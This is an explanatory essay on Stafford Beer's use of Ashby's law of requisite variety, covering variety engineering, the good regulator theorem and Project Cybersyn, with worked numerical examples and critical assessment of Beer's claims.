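# Stafford Beer on requisite variety, variety engineering and the limits of control

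## What is the law of requisite variety, and what did Beer take from it?

The law of requisite variety is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes within a desired set, such as a thermostat, a manager or a ministry. According to the law, a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes only as far as its own range of responses allows. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, published the law in 1956. Stafford Beer (1926–2002) applied it to running firms and governments.

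Beer came to the subject through the steel industry, joining the United Steel Companies after he left the army. He became production controller at one of its firms, Samuel Fox, a job that had not existed before, according to Rosenhead (2003), in *Obituary Stafford Beer*. He then persuaded the general manager to set up a group for operational research, the use of scientific methods in practical decisions, and built it up to 70 or more professionals. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, later called Beer the father of management cybernetics. In *The Viable System Model*, looking back over thirty years of this work, Beer (1989) wrote that Ashby's law is to management science what Newton's laws are to physics.

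### Counting states

Variety is the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, as counted by a given observer for a given purpose. Beer illustrated this with a group of forty people, each of whom has two possible states, such as present or absent. Each added person doubles the number of states for the group, so a modest department of forty has 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 possible states. If everyone instructs each of the thirty-nine others, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 one-way channels. If each channel is either in use or silent, there are 2^1560 possible patterns, a number with 470 digits.

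Because these numbers grow so fast, Ashby often measured variety in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2. The forty people then have a variety of 40 bits, and when independent systems are combined, their bits are added.

A system's variety depends on which differences the observer distinguishes. A payroll clerk who only needs to know how many of the forty turned up distinguishes 41 states, from 0 to 40. Ashby's example was a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close up can distinguish 64 states, but one too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. Schwaninger and Ott make the same point with a light bulb in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?* Someone reading a book cares whether the bulb is on or off, while an electrician also wants to know whether a dark bulb is intact or broken. A figure for the variety of a market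 or a hospital therefore means little unless the person giving it says what they are distinguishing and why.

Counting a system's possible states can also exaggerate how hard it is to control. Beer points out that controlling all this variety would be daunting if every state were equally likely, but they are not. He adds an idea from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), that one variable may both disturb a system and trigger the response to that disturbance. Nightfall, for instance, darkens a street and also triggers a photocell that turns on the lamps. An observer who doesn't notice that nightfall causes both will find the street better regulated than they would expect.

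### Ashby's table

Ashby described regulation as a game with four elements. A disturbance, D, comes first, and the regulator makes a response, R. A table, T, gives the outcome, E, for each pair of disturbance and response, and only some outcomes are acceptable. For an automatic pilot, D includes gusts of wind and passengers moving about the cabin, R is the setting of the controls, T is the mechanics of the aircraft, and E is its yaw, pitch and roll.

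The law requires only that different disturbances give different outcomes when the response is the same. A regulator that always responded the same way would then leave as much variety in the outcomes as there was in the disturbances.

Now let the regulator follow any rule it likes for matching responses to disturbances, and sort the disturbances into groups according to the response each one receives. There are at most as many groups as responses, so at least one group must contain |D| / |R| disturbances or more, where |D| and |R| are the numbers of disturbances and responses. All the members of that group meet the same response. By the condition, they all lead to different outcomes. Hence

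|E| ≥ |D| / |R|

or, in bits,

log₂|E| ≥ log₂|D| − log₂|R|.

The variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator. If the disturbances are fixed, only giving the regulator more responses can lower that minimum.

To illustrate the law, suppose the disturbance d can be any whole number from 0 to 5, the response r can be 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the remainder when d − 2r is divided by 6, after adding 6 if d − 2r is negative. Each column below contains six different numbers, so the condition holds.

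| Disturbance d | Outcome if r = 0 | Outcome if r = 1 | Outcome if r = 2 | A good choice of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the choices in the last column, the outcome is always 0 or 1. That reduces six possible outcomes to two, the fewest any policy can achieve, because six disturbances divided by three responses is two. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of roughly 2.58 and the responses 1.58, which leaves 1 for the outcomes.

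The law gives a necessary condition for regulation but not a sufficient one, because what a regulator can achieve depends on what its responses do as well as on how many it has. Suppose the regulator gets three more responses, so that r runs from 0 to 5 and there are as many responses as disturbances. The law would now permit a single outcome, but the table still does not. Because 2r is always even, the outcome is odd whenever the disturbance is odd and even otherwise, whatever the regulator does. The three extra responses only repeat the effects of the first three.

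The regulator needs fewer responses when more outcomes are acceptable. If only the outcome 0 is acceptable, the law requires at least six responses. If both 0 and 1 are acceptable, three are enough in this table, and if 0, 1, 4 and 5 are all acceptable, r = 0 and r = 1 are enough. In general, with k acceptable outcomes, the regulator needs at least |D| / k responses.

Ashby also allowed for surroundings that reduce the effect of disturbances without any action by the regulator. If, under a fixed response, up to m disturbances can lead to the same outcome, the minimum variety of outcomes drops by a further log₂ m bits. His example of a passive block was the tortoise's shell, which reduces a great variety of bites and blows to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. His example of the opposite extreme was a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry every thrust.

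### What Beer made of the law

Beer first used the law to argue against a request he often heard from managers, for a simple control system that could not go wrong. He answered in *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) that "simple" controls have too little variety to cope with the variety around them, so that "far from not going wrong they cannot go right". He says he learned this while working as production controller.

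"Cannot go right" overstates the theorem. In the table above, a control that always answers r = 0 still lands on 0 or 1 in two cases out of six, but it cannot go right every time. That may be a serious enough failing for a steelworks, where the plan has to survive whichever breakdown or late delivery turns up that week. But the force of the remark depends on how narrow the target is and how much the surroundings absorb on their own, and a simple rule can be adequate where the tolerance is wide.

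Beer also changed the assumption about what the regulator knows. Ashby's table is fully visible to the regulator. Beer treated it as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can watch but whose inner rules are hidden. He says he learned this in military operational research, because enemies do not publish their rules. A firm facing a market is in much the same position. It may have plenty of responses available and still not know which of them suits a given disturbance, a difficulty in addition to the one Ashby's inequality measures.

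Ashby's slogan was that only variety can destroy variety, but Beer came to prefer "absorb". Schwaninger and Ott date the change to a book of his from 1985, but Beer was already using "absorb" in *Designing Freedom*, which The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The Massey Lectures* lists as the 1973 series of those radio talks. He never quite dropped "destroy", since both versions appear in his 1989 paper. The mathematics is the same either way. "Destroy" describes the fall in the number of outcomes, while "absorb" suggests one quantity taking up another, which suited Beer because he wanted to apply the law to the balance between managers and the things they manage.

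Along with that picture, Beer made a stronger claim about how much variety is needed. *Beer's ideas*, a web page on his work, quotes his *Management Science* (1968) as saying that the control must be able to generate "as much" variety as the situation. That can still mean "at least as much", which is how Schwaninger and Ott state the law, but by the 1973 lectures Beer was asking for exactly equal variety. In a principle published in 1979, he also predicted that managerial, operational and environmental varieties "tend to equate", and told designers to ensure that they do so with the least damage to people and to cost.

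Ashby's result does not support the word "exactly". It is an inequality, and it allows spare responses. Nor does it always require as many responses as disturbances, since three responses held six disturbances within a target of two. Equal numbers may not even be enough, since six responses failed to hold the same disturbances to one. The numbers do match for a successful regulator if situations count as different only when they call for different responses. But that equality comes from the way of counting, and a manager could not use it to find out beforehand how many responses will be enough. Beer's version works well as a rule of thumb for spotting a regulator that is hopelessly short of responses, but it overstates the theorem.

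### Two objections

Critics told Beer that the law was a tautology, true by definition, and also a truism, too obvious to be worth stating. He answered the first charge by saying that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong". He answered the second by asking, if the law is so obvious, "why do managers constantly act as if it were false?" One of his examples was the Finance Act, the British tax statute, which he thought lacked the variety to regulate tax evasion.

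The first answer is sound but incomplete. Ashby held that the law does not depend on experiment, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table, and he granted that in simple cases it is hardly worth stating. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in light and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law was useful in systems too large to understand by intuition.

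Beer's second answer is less secure. If managers neglect a principle, reminding them of it may be useful, but their neglect does not show that the principle explains any particular failure. To show that the Finance Act fails because it lacks variety, someone would have to specify which forms of evasion count as different, which responses the tax authorities have, and how much evasion is tolerable. The theorem is certain, but whether it applies to a given ministry or firm is a matter of fact, and Beer mostly asserts in passing that it does.

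Ashby raised the other objection. Beer held that requisite variety applies to the channels that carry information, to the transducers that translate it when it crosses a boundary (a clerk who codes complaints under headings, for example), and to whole blocks of variety, such as everything a market can do compared with everything a management can do. Ashby accepted the channels, and the transducers as a special case of them, but he was not satisfied that one could compare whole blocks.

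Beer guessed that Ashby thought in terms of channels because he had derived the law from the communication theory of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. But Ashby wrote in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) that the law came out of work on regulation in biology, and that he only later saw that it was related to Shannon's tenth theorem, which limits how much noise a correction channel can remove. The doubt about blocks therefore needs to be answered on its merits.

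Beer took his example from psychiatry, Ashby's own profession. Mental illnesses have very high variety, since perhaps no two patients have ever had exactly the same syndrome, and psychiatrists have a vast vocabulary for describing them. But Beer could list only a handful of treatments: psychoanalysis, convulsive therapy, tranquillisers, deep narcosis and surgery. However precisely a psychiatrist describes the illness, the patient gets one of these few, so better description and reporting do not help when the shortage is in treatments. Beer drew the same conclusion about management, where a better telephone line does not make an order to cut all stocks or costs by 10 per cent any less crude.

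The example shows that wide channels cannot make up for a limited set of responses, but Ashby's scheme already covers this. The treatments are the regulator's moves, and Ashby regarded the regulator as a channel from the disturbance to the action taken, so a clinic with five treatments is a narrow channel however much its filing system can hold. The example does not show that psychiatry needs as many treatments as there are syndromes, because one drug might relieve a thousand of them, just as one shell stops many kinds of bite. Whether five treatments are too few depends on which illnesses each one helps and what counts as a recovery, and the sizes of the two blocks show neither.

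## How does variety engineering work?

Beer saw two remedies for a regulator that has too little variety for its task. It can reduce, or attenuate, the variety that reaches it, for example by filtering, grouping or refusing. It can also increase, or amplify, its own variety through more staff, better tools or delegation. Most organisations do some of both, and Beer called the design of these attenuators and amplifiers variety engineering. Schwaninger and Ott credit the term to his book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), but he had already used it in his 1973 lectures, available as *Designing Freedom* (1993).

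Beer traced the two remedies to a passage in which Ashby divided the variety that reaches an organism into two parts. The organism has to block one part, and the regulator can recode the other and use it to block the first.

In Ashby's table, attenuation lowers the number of disturbances and amplification raises the number of responses. Halving the disturbances helps as much as doubling the responses, since either narrows the gap by one bit. Suppose a manager faces 1,024 times as many situations as they can handle, a gap of 10 bits. They could treat every 64 situations as one, which removes 6 bits of the gap, and find 16 times as many responses, which removes the other 4. Any other mixture that adds up to 10 bits would also meet the law's minimum. The choice between mixtures depends on the resources the extra responses require and on what the manager loses by ignoring differences between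 situations.

### The department store

In the lectures, Beer used a department store as an example. Customers want many different things, and the store has to match each customer with something it sells. Its departments are an attenuator. If the store stocks 10,000 lines in 20 departments of equal size, a customer who finds the right department has only 500 to look through, and the staff there need to know only those 500. The customers do most of the sorting themselves by reading the signs.

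Dividing a store into departments fails for a customer whose request doesn't match the divisions, such as someone who wants a present for an uncle who fishes. The information desk deals with these cases. Its staff need a rough idea of what every department sells so they can direct the customer to one that might help.

Ideally, each customer would have their own salesman to go round the store with them and deal with whatever they asked. No store could afford that, so one salesman serves many customers, which works as long as they do not all want him at once.

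When they do, a queue forms. Beer treated queues as a sign of relaxation time, the time a system takes to settle after a disturbance. Suppose ten customers an hour come to a counter where the salesman can serve twelve. If a coach party adds twenty people, the queue shrinks by two an hour and takes ten hours to clear. A salesman who could serve fifteen an hour would clear it in four. If coach parties keep arriving before the last queue has gone, the counter never settles, even though the salesman has the right answer for every customer, because he doesn't have enough time. The simple form of Ashby's table leaves out time.

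### Cheaper ways to reduce variety

Unlike the store, which hires people who can adapt to the customer, an insurer fits the customer into one of its categories and quotes the terms for that category. This is cheap and may be good enough for most drivers or householders, but someone who fits no category well may pay the wrong price or go without cover.

Beer also described three crude attenuators: appointing a boss, making rules, and "shooting the cat", which means getting rid of whatever is causing the trouble. In the department of forty people from the previous section, if all instructions have to go through a boss, the 1,560 one-way channels fall to 78, one in each direction between the boss and each of the other thirty-nine. If everyone obeys a rule to be at work by nine, only one of the 2^40 possible patterns of attendance remains. Dismissing one troublesome person halves the possible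 patterns of attendance and removes 78 of the original channels.

These methods are quick, but they remove useful variety along with the rest. A boss who insists on handling every message stops two clerks from giving each other contradictory orders, but also from swapping shifts when one is ill.

### Amplifiers and attenuators on the wrong side

Beer complained that institutions put their amplifiers and attenuators in the wrong places. Managers have less variety than the public they serve, so they need to attenuate what comes in and amplify what they can offer in return. He thought computers, for example, should filter data for managers and widen the public's options, but institutions were using them to flood managers with data. An insurer could use a computer to work out terms for each customer individually, which would increase the number of responses it can make. Using the computer only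 to print longer reports on the existing categories would give managers more to read without giving customers more choice.

Filtering can also hide differences that matter, as Beer explained in a 1964 lecture on scientific models. Accountants often cost a factory's production as if its three shifts were identical. This gives them a third as many figures to handle, but nobody can work back from the total to find which shift caused a rise in costs. Beer accepted this kind of simplification if someone had chosen it deliberately and remembered that it was a limitation. His advice to filter data for managers is therefore incomplete until someone decides which differences the managers don't need to see.

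Managers cannot amplify every instruction. Beer used a map reference as an example of one that amplifies well. Six figures can direct someone to any one of a million squares because the sender and the receiver have the same map. A department ordered to cut costs by 10 per cent has nothing comparable to that map to work from.

### Four principles for a design

Beer set out four principles of organisation in *The Heart of Enterprise*. They concern management, the operation it runs and the environment, such as a shop's managers, its sales floor and its customers. In plain words, they are:

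1. The varieties of management, operation and environment tend to become equal, and designers should bring this about with the least damage to people and to cost.
2. Each channel between them must be able to carry more relevant information in a given time than the sender produces in that time.
3. Wherever information crosses a boundary, someone or something translates it, and the translator must be able to make at least as many distinctions as the channel can carry.
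4. All of this must continue through time, without gaps or delays.

A shop might receive 300 complaints a week and report them to head office. If the report has room for only 50, the channel is too small. If it has room for all 300 but the clerk has to put them under five headings, the translation loses most of the differences between them. If the report arrives a month late, head office will be dealing with last month's problems.

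Nobody can satisfy the principle about delays literally, because every report takes time to write and read. It is more reasonable to require that the delay be short compared with the time the situation takes to change. The principle about balance is harder to apply, because it requires comparing whole blocks, a comparison Ashby doubted.

### Does a regulator need a model?

Even with enough time and stock, a salesman has to know which item will suit which customer. Beer therefore required a regulator to contain a model of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) gives the best-known argument for this, but its theorem is weaker than the title suggests.

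Conant and Ashby assumed that events in the system occur with fixed frequencies, and that each event and the regulator's response to it together determine an outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread. If p(z) is the probability of outcome z, then

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

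All the responses an optimal regulator makes to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could shift some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. That would make the probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy, which an optimal regulator has already minimized. The regulator can therefore pick one response to each event and always use it, with no loss of performance. Each event then has a single response, so there is a function h from events to responses. Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model of the system because of this function.

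They acknowledged that this covers only the simplest optimal regulators. In the previous section's table, once the regulator has six responses, r = 4 has the same effect as r = 1. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them does as well as one that always uses r = 1, but its response is not a function of the disturbance.

The larger weakness is that "model" means so little here. A clerk with a list that pairs each type of complaint with a standard reply has such a function, but may have no idea why customers complain. If one reply were best for every complaint, a clerk who always sent it would also have a model in this sense. According to Beer, Ashby used to remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for someone interested only in its extension in space and time. The proof also assumes that the regulator can match its response to the event, so it doesn't help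 a manager who cannot tell what has happened.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a different theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. It covers every good regulator in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. They call a regulator good if, from at least one starting point, it and its surroundings stay within a desired set of states indefinitely. An observer can then interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which the regulator updates consistently as it receives input. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

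Neither theorem shows that a firm needs a detailed model of its market. A more practical reason for Beer's requirement is that managers often meet situations that nobody has dealt with before, which a list of past answers does not cover.

### Making the factory drink its own water

Designers can sometimes reduce the amount of regulation a system needs. Schwaninger and Ott describe a factory that draws clean water from a river and discharges polluted water further downstream. The authorities usually respond with prohibitions and penalties. The alternative, which Schwaninger says he owes to Beer, is to make the factory draw its water downstream of its own discharge. The factory then suffers from any pollution it causes, so it has a reason to keep the water clean. Schwaninger and Ott estimate that this change reduces the factory variety the authorities face from practically infinite to roughly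 1.

They present this as an idealised case that may not work exactly as described, and a variety of 1 is certainly too low. The factory could still discharge substances that kill fish but do not harm its own processes. It could also clean the water at the intake or buy water elsewhere, and the authority would have to check that the pipes had not been moved. The change would still make the factory's most damaging option, dumping waste without consequences for itself, much less attractive, and inspectors would have less to do.

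### Can anyone measure variety?

Nobody arrived at the factory's "infinite" or its "1" by counting, but counting is easy for simple devices. Beer held that one can calculate the variety a black box might generate without opening it. For example, a box with two switches and a lamp has four switch settings. The lamp may be on or off for each setting, so the box might behave in 2^4 = 16 ways.

Schwaninger and Ott try something similar for a catering business. If its managers have to settle five aspects of the business, such as products and distribution channels, and have four options for each, there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible designs. Schwaninger and Ott then divide some of these aspects more finely and add others, such as regions, to make eleven. This raises the total to 4^11 = 4,194,304, which means the same business has 4,096 times as much variety because they have described it in more detail.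 If its managers then fix four of the eleven aspects, the number of designs falls by a factor of 256, to 16,384.

The factor of 256 is informative because anyone who uses the same description will get it. The total reflects the description more than the business, and it assumes that every option can be combined with every other. It also covers only one side of the comparison, since Schwaninger and Ott give no number for what the manager can do and say only that the gap is huge.

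Variety can be measured when people can agree on a fairly short list of states. A complaints office with thirty kinds of complaint and five remedies can find out which complaints none of the remedies resolves, and whether a sixth would help. For a whole firm or ministry, the law of requisite variety mostly helps people ask which differences are getting lost, and where. But an analyst who lists the states only after a failure can always find enough distinctions to make the regulator look inadequate.

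Beer wrote that someone who knew his methods could identify half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, and that this speed gave him confidence in the methods. But he also wrote that nobody had kept a systematic archive of their applications, so it is hard to know from his record as a consultant how often the diagnoses were right.

### Is there a third remedy?

The writer Dan Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, lists three options for a controller whose system is becoming more complicated: become smarter, make the system simpler, or give up trying to control it at that level of detail. Becoming smarter is Beer's amplification and simplifying the system is his attenuation, but giving up control of the detail is neither. Davies thinks many people are really giving up that control when they pretend to be getting smarter, for example when they hire professional managers and delegate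 to them.

This third option is consistent with Ashby's law, because a regulator needs fewer responses when more outcomes are acceptable. The disturbances and the available responses stay the same, and only the target changes. Beer's two remedies are the only ones if the target is fixed, but managers can often change it.

Whether delegation amplifies a person's variety depends on what that person still cares about. Suppose the head of a chain of shops lets each shop manager draw up the staff rota. If she will accept any rota that keeps the shop open, she has given up control of the detail. If she wants a particular kind of rota and expects the managers to produce it, she is using their variety to amplify her own, and she needs a way to check the results.

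Details that a manager stops controlling may still be regulated. Schwaninger and Ott note that an environment can absorb some of its own variety by organising itself, with no effort from the manager, as customers do when they form a queue without being told. But Beer warned that a parent company which leaves a new subsidiary with all its variety is very likely to face a reverse takeover, in which the subsidiary ends up in charge.

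Davies adds that the varieties of system and regulator will come into balance whatever anyone does, so the only choice is whether it happens "the nice way" or "the nasty way". He takes this from Beer's principle about balance, but it does not follow from Ashby's theorem. When a regulator has too few responses, outcomes vary more widely, and this can last as long as people put up with it. A shop, for example, can have long queues for years. The wait may eventually drive away enough customers to shorten the queues, or lead the owner to hire more staff, but that depends on how patient the customers are and whether they can shop elsewhere.

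## What did Beer say managers and governments cannot regulate?

Besides criticising the Finance Act, Beer wrote in his 1989 paper that monetary controls lack the variety to regulate the economy and that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime. He made a similar complaint about health screening and the agencies that police pollution. He thought that people who want cheaper methods often "attempt to repeal the Law of Requisite Variety itself".

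Beer's claims are about the controls that governments use, not about what any government could ever achieve. He thought governments could redesign all three regulators on cybernetic principles.

### What the law allows

Even so, Ashby's law does not support claims this absolute, because a regulator with too few responses can still narrow the range of outcomes. Beer makes this point in his own summary of the law, shortly before the three claims, where he notes that a regulator with two states can halve the variety of the outcomes. A tax law may therefore prevent most evasion even if it has too little variety to end it.

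Counting offences and procedures would not show whether the police can suppress crime. Suppose they face 1,000 kinds of offence and have 20 procedures. If, under any one procedure, every kind of offence led to a different outcome, the police could not reduce the number of outcomes below 1,000 / 20 = 50. But one procedure can deal with many kinds of offence, as when a street patrol deters burglars, vandals and car thieves. If up to 50 kinds of offence can have the same outcome under one procedure, the minimum falls to 1.

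Variety also does not measure how often things happen. If a police force halved burglaries, burglary would still be a possible outcome, so a count of possible states would show no improvement. Most people would still say the police were regulating crime better.

The claim about monetary controls depends on what "regulate the economy" means. A central bank with a single interest rate cannot set different rates for a booming city and a depressed port. If prices and unemployment rise together, a higher rate may slow inflation but increase unemployment further. But if the bank only has to keep average inflation between 1 and 3 per cent, it can ignore most differences between towns and may need far fewer responses.

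Beer did not measure the varieties in any of these cases. Inflation, tax evasion and crime could persist for reasons other than a shortage of variety. A tax authority might have the powers it needs and choose not to use them, or a government might decide that more inspectors would cost more than they would recover. Beer could reply that staff and money are part of a regulator's variety. But if every failure counts as a shortage of variety, the claim no longer helps explain why a particular tax law fails.

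### Can a finite brain understand the world?

In his lectures, Beer suggested that some systems may be beyond human understanding. The brain is finite, and he thought it might never understand global ecology or world government.

No brain can keep track of every state of the world's ecology, since even a department of forty people has over a trillion possible states. But people rarely need to track every state of something to understand it. They can explain the tides without following each drop of water. Regulation does not always require full understanding either. A limit on catches may protect a fish stock even if nobody understands the whole ocean, and many people can jointly run something that none of them could describe completely. The brain's finite size is a good reason to distrust a minister who claims to know everything about the country, but it does not show which problems are too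 large for people working together with good tools.

### How a government sees a country

Beer thought that governments also throw away variety they need. He described four attenuators that stand between a government and the country it governs.

Government departments often use out-of-date models of the country. A department collects figures that fit its model, so a problem that has developed since the model was made, or that falls between two departments, may not appear in anyone's figures.

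Governments also model firms as static, but firms constantly adjust to their suppliers, customers and rivals. Two steelworks with the same output and workforce may look identical in official statistics even though one is recovering and the other is about to close.

Totals and averages remove still more. Beer compared them to the average temperature of the patients in a hospital. If five patients have a temperature of 35°C and five have 39°C, the average is a healthy 37°C, although all ten are ill. Totals and averages are sometimes useful, though. A health ministry needs a total to decide how much vaccine to buy, and the differences between hospitals matter only when it decides where to send the vaccine.

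The last attenuator is delay. By the time a department has collected, checked and published its figures, the country has changed.

### A policy half a cycle late

Delay can make a well-meant policy harmful. Suppose that, without any policy, output would rise to 4 per cent above its trend, fall to 4 per cent below it two years later, and repeat this cycle every four years. The government tries to offset half of any gap it sees. With prompt figures, it would take 2 points off each boom and add 2 points in each slump, halving the swings.

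Suppose the figures arrive two years late, which is half a cycle. The government then cuts spending during the slump because its figures show the earlier boom, and spends more during the next boom because they show the slump.

| Year | Gap without policy | Gap the government sees | Effect of policy | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | no figures yet | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | −4 | +4 | −2 | −6 |
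| 5 | +4 | −6 | +3 | +7 |
| 7 | −4 | +7 | −3.5 | −7.5 |

The swings approach 8 per cent, twice what they would have been if the government had done nothing, because their size, s, stops changing only when s = 4 + s/2.

Shorter delays do less harm. A mild policy still helps if it takes effect within about a quarter of a cycle, which here is one year. But that year has to include the time needed to collect the figures, for the government to decide, and for the policy to work.

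The example also assumes that the government treats old figures as current. If it knew the cycle was perfectly regular, it could infer from a boom two years ago that the economy was now in a slump, and respond correctly. Real economies are less regular, so forecasting reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Shocks that come too fast

Beer's general hypothesis was that shocks now reach institutions faster than the institutions can settle. When an institution is in trouble, its leaders tend to add rules. He thought the added rules made the institution less stable, because they take away the flexibility it needs to recover.

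Suppose an office receives a surge of 64 extra cases and clears half of those remaining each month. If a surge comes every six months, only one extra case is left when the next arrives. If a surge comes every month, the backlog just after each surge climbs from 64 towards 128. If a new rule then slows the office's work so that it clears only a quarter of the backlog each month, that backlog climbs towards 256.

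This office's backlog never settles, but it does not grow forever. If an office could clear only a fixed number of cases a month and the surges brought in more than that, its backlog would grow without limit. Beer's hypothesis does not distinguish these two conditions, although only the first could be tolerable for years.

A rule can slow the office down, such as one that requires a second signature, or speed it up, such as one that lets clerks settle small claims without asking a supervisor.

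Beer's evidence consisted of examples and general observations about the pace of change. He gave no figures for how often shocks arrive or how long institutions take to recover. In 1989, he still cited universities as institutions that exist without being effective, and hospitals as ones that exist without being efficient. He also suggested that society is short of damping mechanisms, which make oscillations die away. A struggling hospital is consistent with his hypothesis, but its problems could also result from too little money or poor management.

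To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to define a shock in advance, then measure the time between shocks and the time institutions take to recover over several decades. For a system of courts, the hypothesis would be wrong if surges of cases had become no more frequent, or if the courts now cleared them correspondingly faster. A fall in backlogs after the courts adopted more rules would count against the part of the hypothesis about rules. But if people call an event a shock only when an institution fails to recover from it, no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

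### What Beer thought could be done

Beer proposed that governments monitor events continuously and report only significant deviations to the people in charge. He also proposed that governments simulate policies before adopting them and revise plans constantly instead of fixing them for several years. Continuous monitoring would shorten reporting delays and could detect a problem at one factory that a national average would hide.

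Any threshold for a significant deviation involves a trade-off. If 500 factories each send in ten figures a day, there are 5,000 figures to check. Suppose the software flags any figure so unusual that ordinary variation would produce it only 1 per cent of the time. Managers would then get about 50 false alarms a day. A stricter limit of 0.1 per cent would reduce these to five, but it would miss more early signs of real trouble.

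### Project Cybersyn

Beer tried to build such a system in Chile. In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian Eden Medina says that Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Beer in July 1971. The socialist president, Salvador Allende, was bringing industry under state control. By the end of that year, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. Beer arrived in November. Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013) quotes his target of making Chilean industry "fully effective in one year".

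The team had little equipment. The national computer centre could offer time on only one mainframe, so Beer proposed connecting it to a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances. The national telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, left over from a purchase by the previous government. Having the machines already mattered because Chile was short of foreign currency and the United States was restricting its credit.

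The project had four parts, which reached different stages:

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | A telex network between the factories and the government | The government used it in the strikes of 1972 and 1973 |
| Cyberstride | Software to detect important changes in production | A temporary version gave its first results in March 1972, but the permanent one still needed a great deal of work |
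| CHECO | A simulator for trying out economic policies | The first version was at an early stage in March 1972 |
| Operations room | A place for officials to view the information and make decisions | The team built a prototype, which Allende visited at the end of 1972 |

Cyberstride was the part of the system meant to report only important changes. When a factory's figures changed, the software estimated whether the change was a passing anomaly, a sudden step to a new level, or the start of a linear or exponential trend. It used Bayesian statistics, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in.

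For example, suppose that nine out of ten sudden drops in a mill's output are one-day faults and the tenth is a lasting fall. Suppose also that output is low again the next day after 5 per cent of one-day faults and 90 per cent of lasting falls. After a second low day, the probability of a lasting fall is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3.

It has risen from 10 to 67 per cent in a day, while a monthly report might not have shown the fall for weeks. But before the permanent software could do this, Chilean researchers had to study every nationalised enterprise, choose which figures to monitor, and set an acceptable range for each.

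### The October strike

The telex network had its main test in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners began a national strike meant to halt the economy. The government used the network to find out which roads were open, keep track of its trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where people needed them most. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina concludes that it helped the government survive.

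This was a success for fast communication. The network helped officials match the trucks they had to the most urgent loads, which they could not have done as well with slow or missing reports. But the strike was not much of a test of the rest of Beer's design. People read the messages and decided what to do, so it did not show whether software could choose what they needed to see, or whether a simulator would improve their policies.

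In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, Edwards tried to measure the effect by estimating how much the strike should have reduced production in each of twenty sectors and comparing this with actual production. Total industrial output fell by roughly 9 per cent. In the four sectors the government prioritised, an index of output was on average 17 points higher than predicted.

This is weak evidence that the network helped, because four sectors picked at random from the twenty would differ from the rest by as much about one time in ten. Edwards also found that the benefit was concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and military distribution. The government might have protected some of these sectors by sending them army trucks, even if it had only had ordinary telephones.

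### What better information could not change

The strike left Flores more doubtful about Cybersyn. According to Medina, he still thought it was useful, but he came to believe that even a finished system could not deal with runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, black-market hoarding or the threat of violence. For example, better information about copper prices would not have let Chile raise them. In terms of Ashby's law, the government had too few responses, and faster communication could not give it more.

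In December 1972, Beer proposed extending cybernetic regulation from production to distribution and consumption. The government would have had more information about shortages and hoarding, but it would still have needed goods to distribute and some way of getting them past its opponents.

During a second truck strike in August 1973, the network again helped officials locate trucks and open roads, but it could not stop people from attacking the vehicles that were still running. Twenty people had died by the middle of the month. A few days before the coup of 11 September, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace, but the move never happened.

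The team never completely implemented the system, as Medina (2011) notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls it a "masterful branding effort". That is a fair criticism of the futuristic operations room, which became the project's best-known image, but it understates the practical value of the telex network in two national emergencies. Because the system was incomplete, neither Chile's economic troubles nor the country's survival of the October strike is evidence of whether Beer's whole method of regulation worked.

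## Why did Beer think control is not domination, and does the law show it?

Beer called a system "in control" when it is ultrastable, or able to adapt smoothly to changes nobody predicted. Obedience is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An army whose soldiers obey every order is out of control if it keeps marching towards a bridge that has collapsed, while a street market may be in control although nobody gives orders.

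"Ultrastable" was Ashby's word. An ordinary thermostat is stable as long as it is wired as designed, but if someone swaps the wires so that the heater comes on when the room is hot, the thermostat makes matters worse. Ashby's homeostat, a machine with four linked units, could recover from faults of this kind. When a unit's variable went outside its limits, the unit kept switching to another setting at random until the whole machine settled. A firm cannot try policies at random until one works, so by "smoothly" Beer was asking for more than the homeostat could do.

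In *The science of the unknowable*, Pickering (2004) connects all of Beer's projects with the view that no amount of knowledge gives people mastery over the world, because events can still surprise them. In his 1959 book, Beer classed a country's economy as a system that nobody is ever likely to describe fully. Managers who cannot foresee every disturbance cannot write an order for each one in advance.

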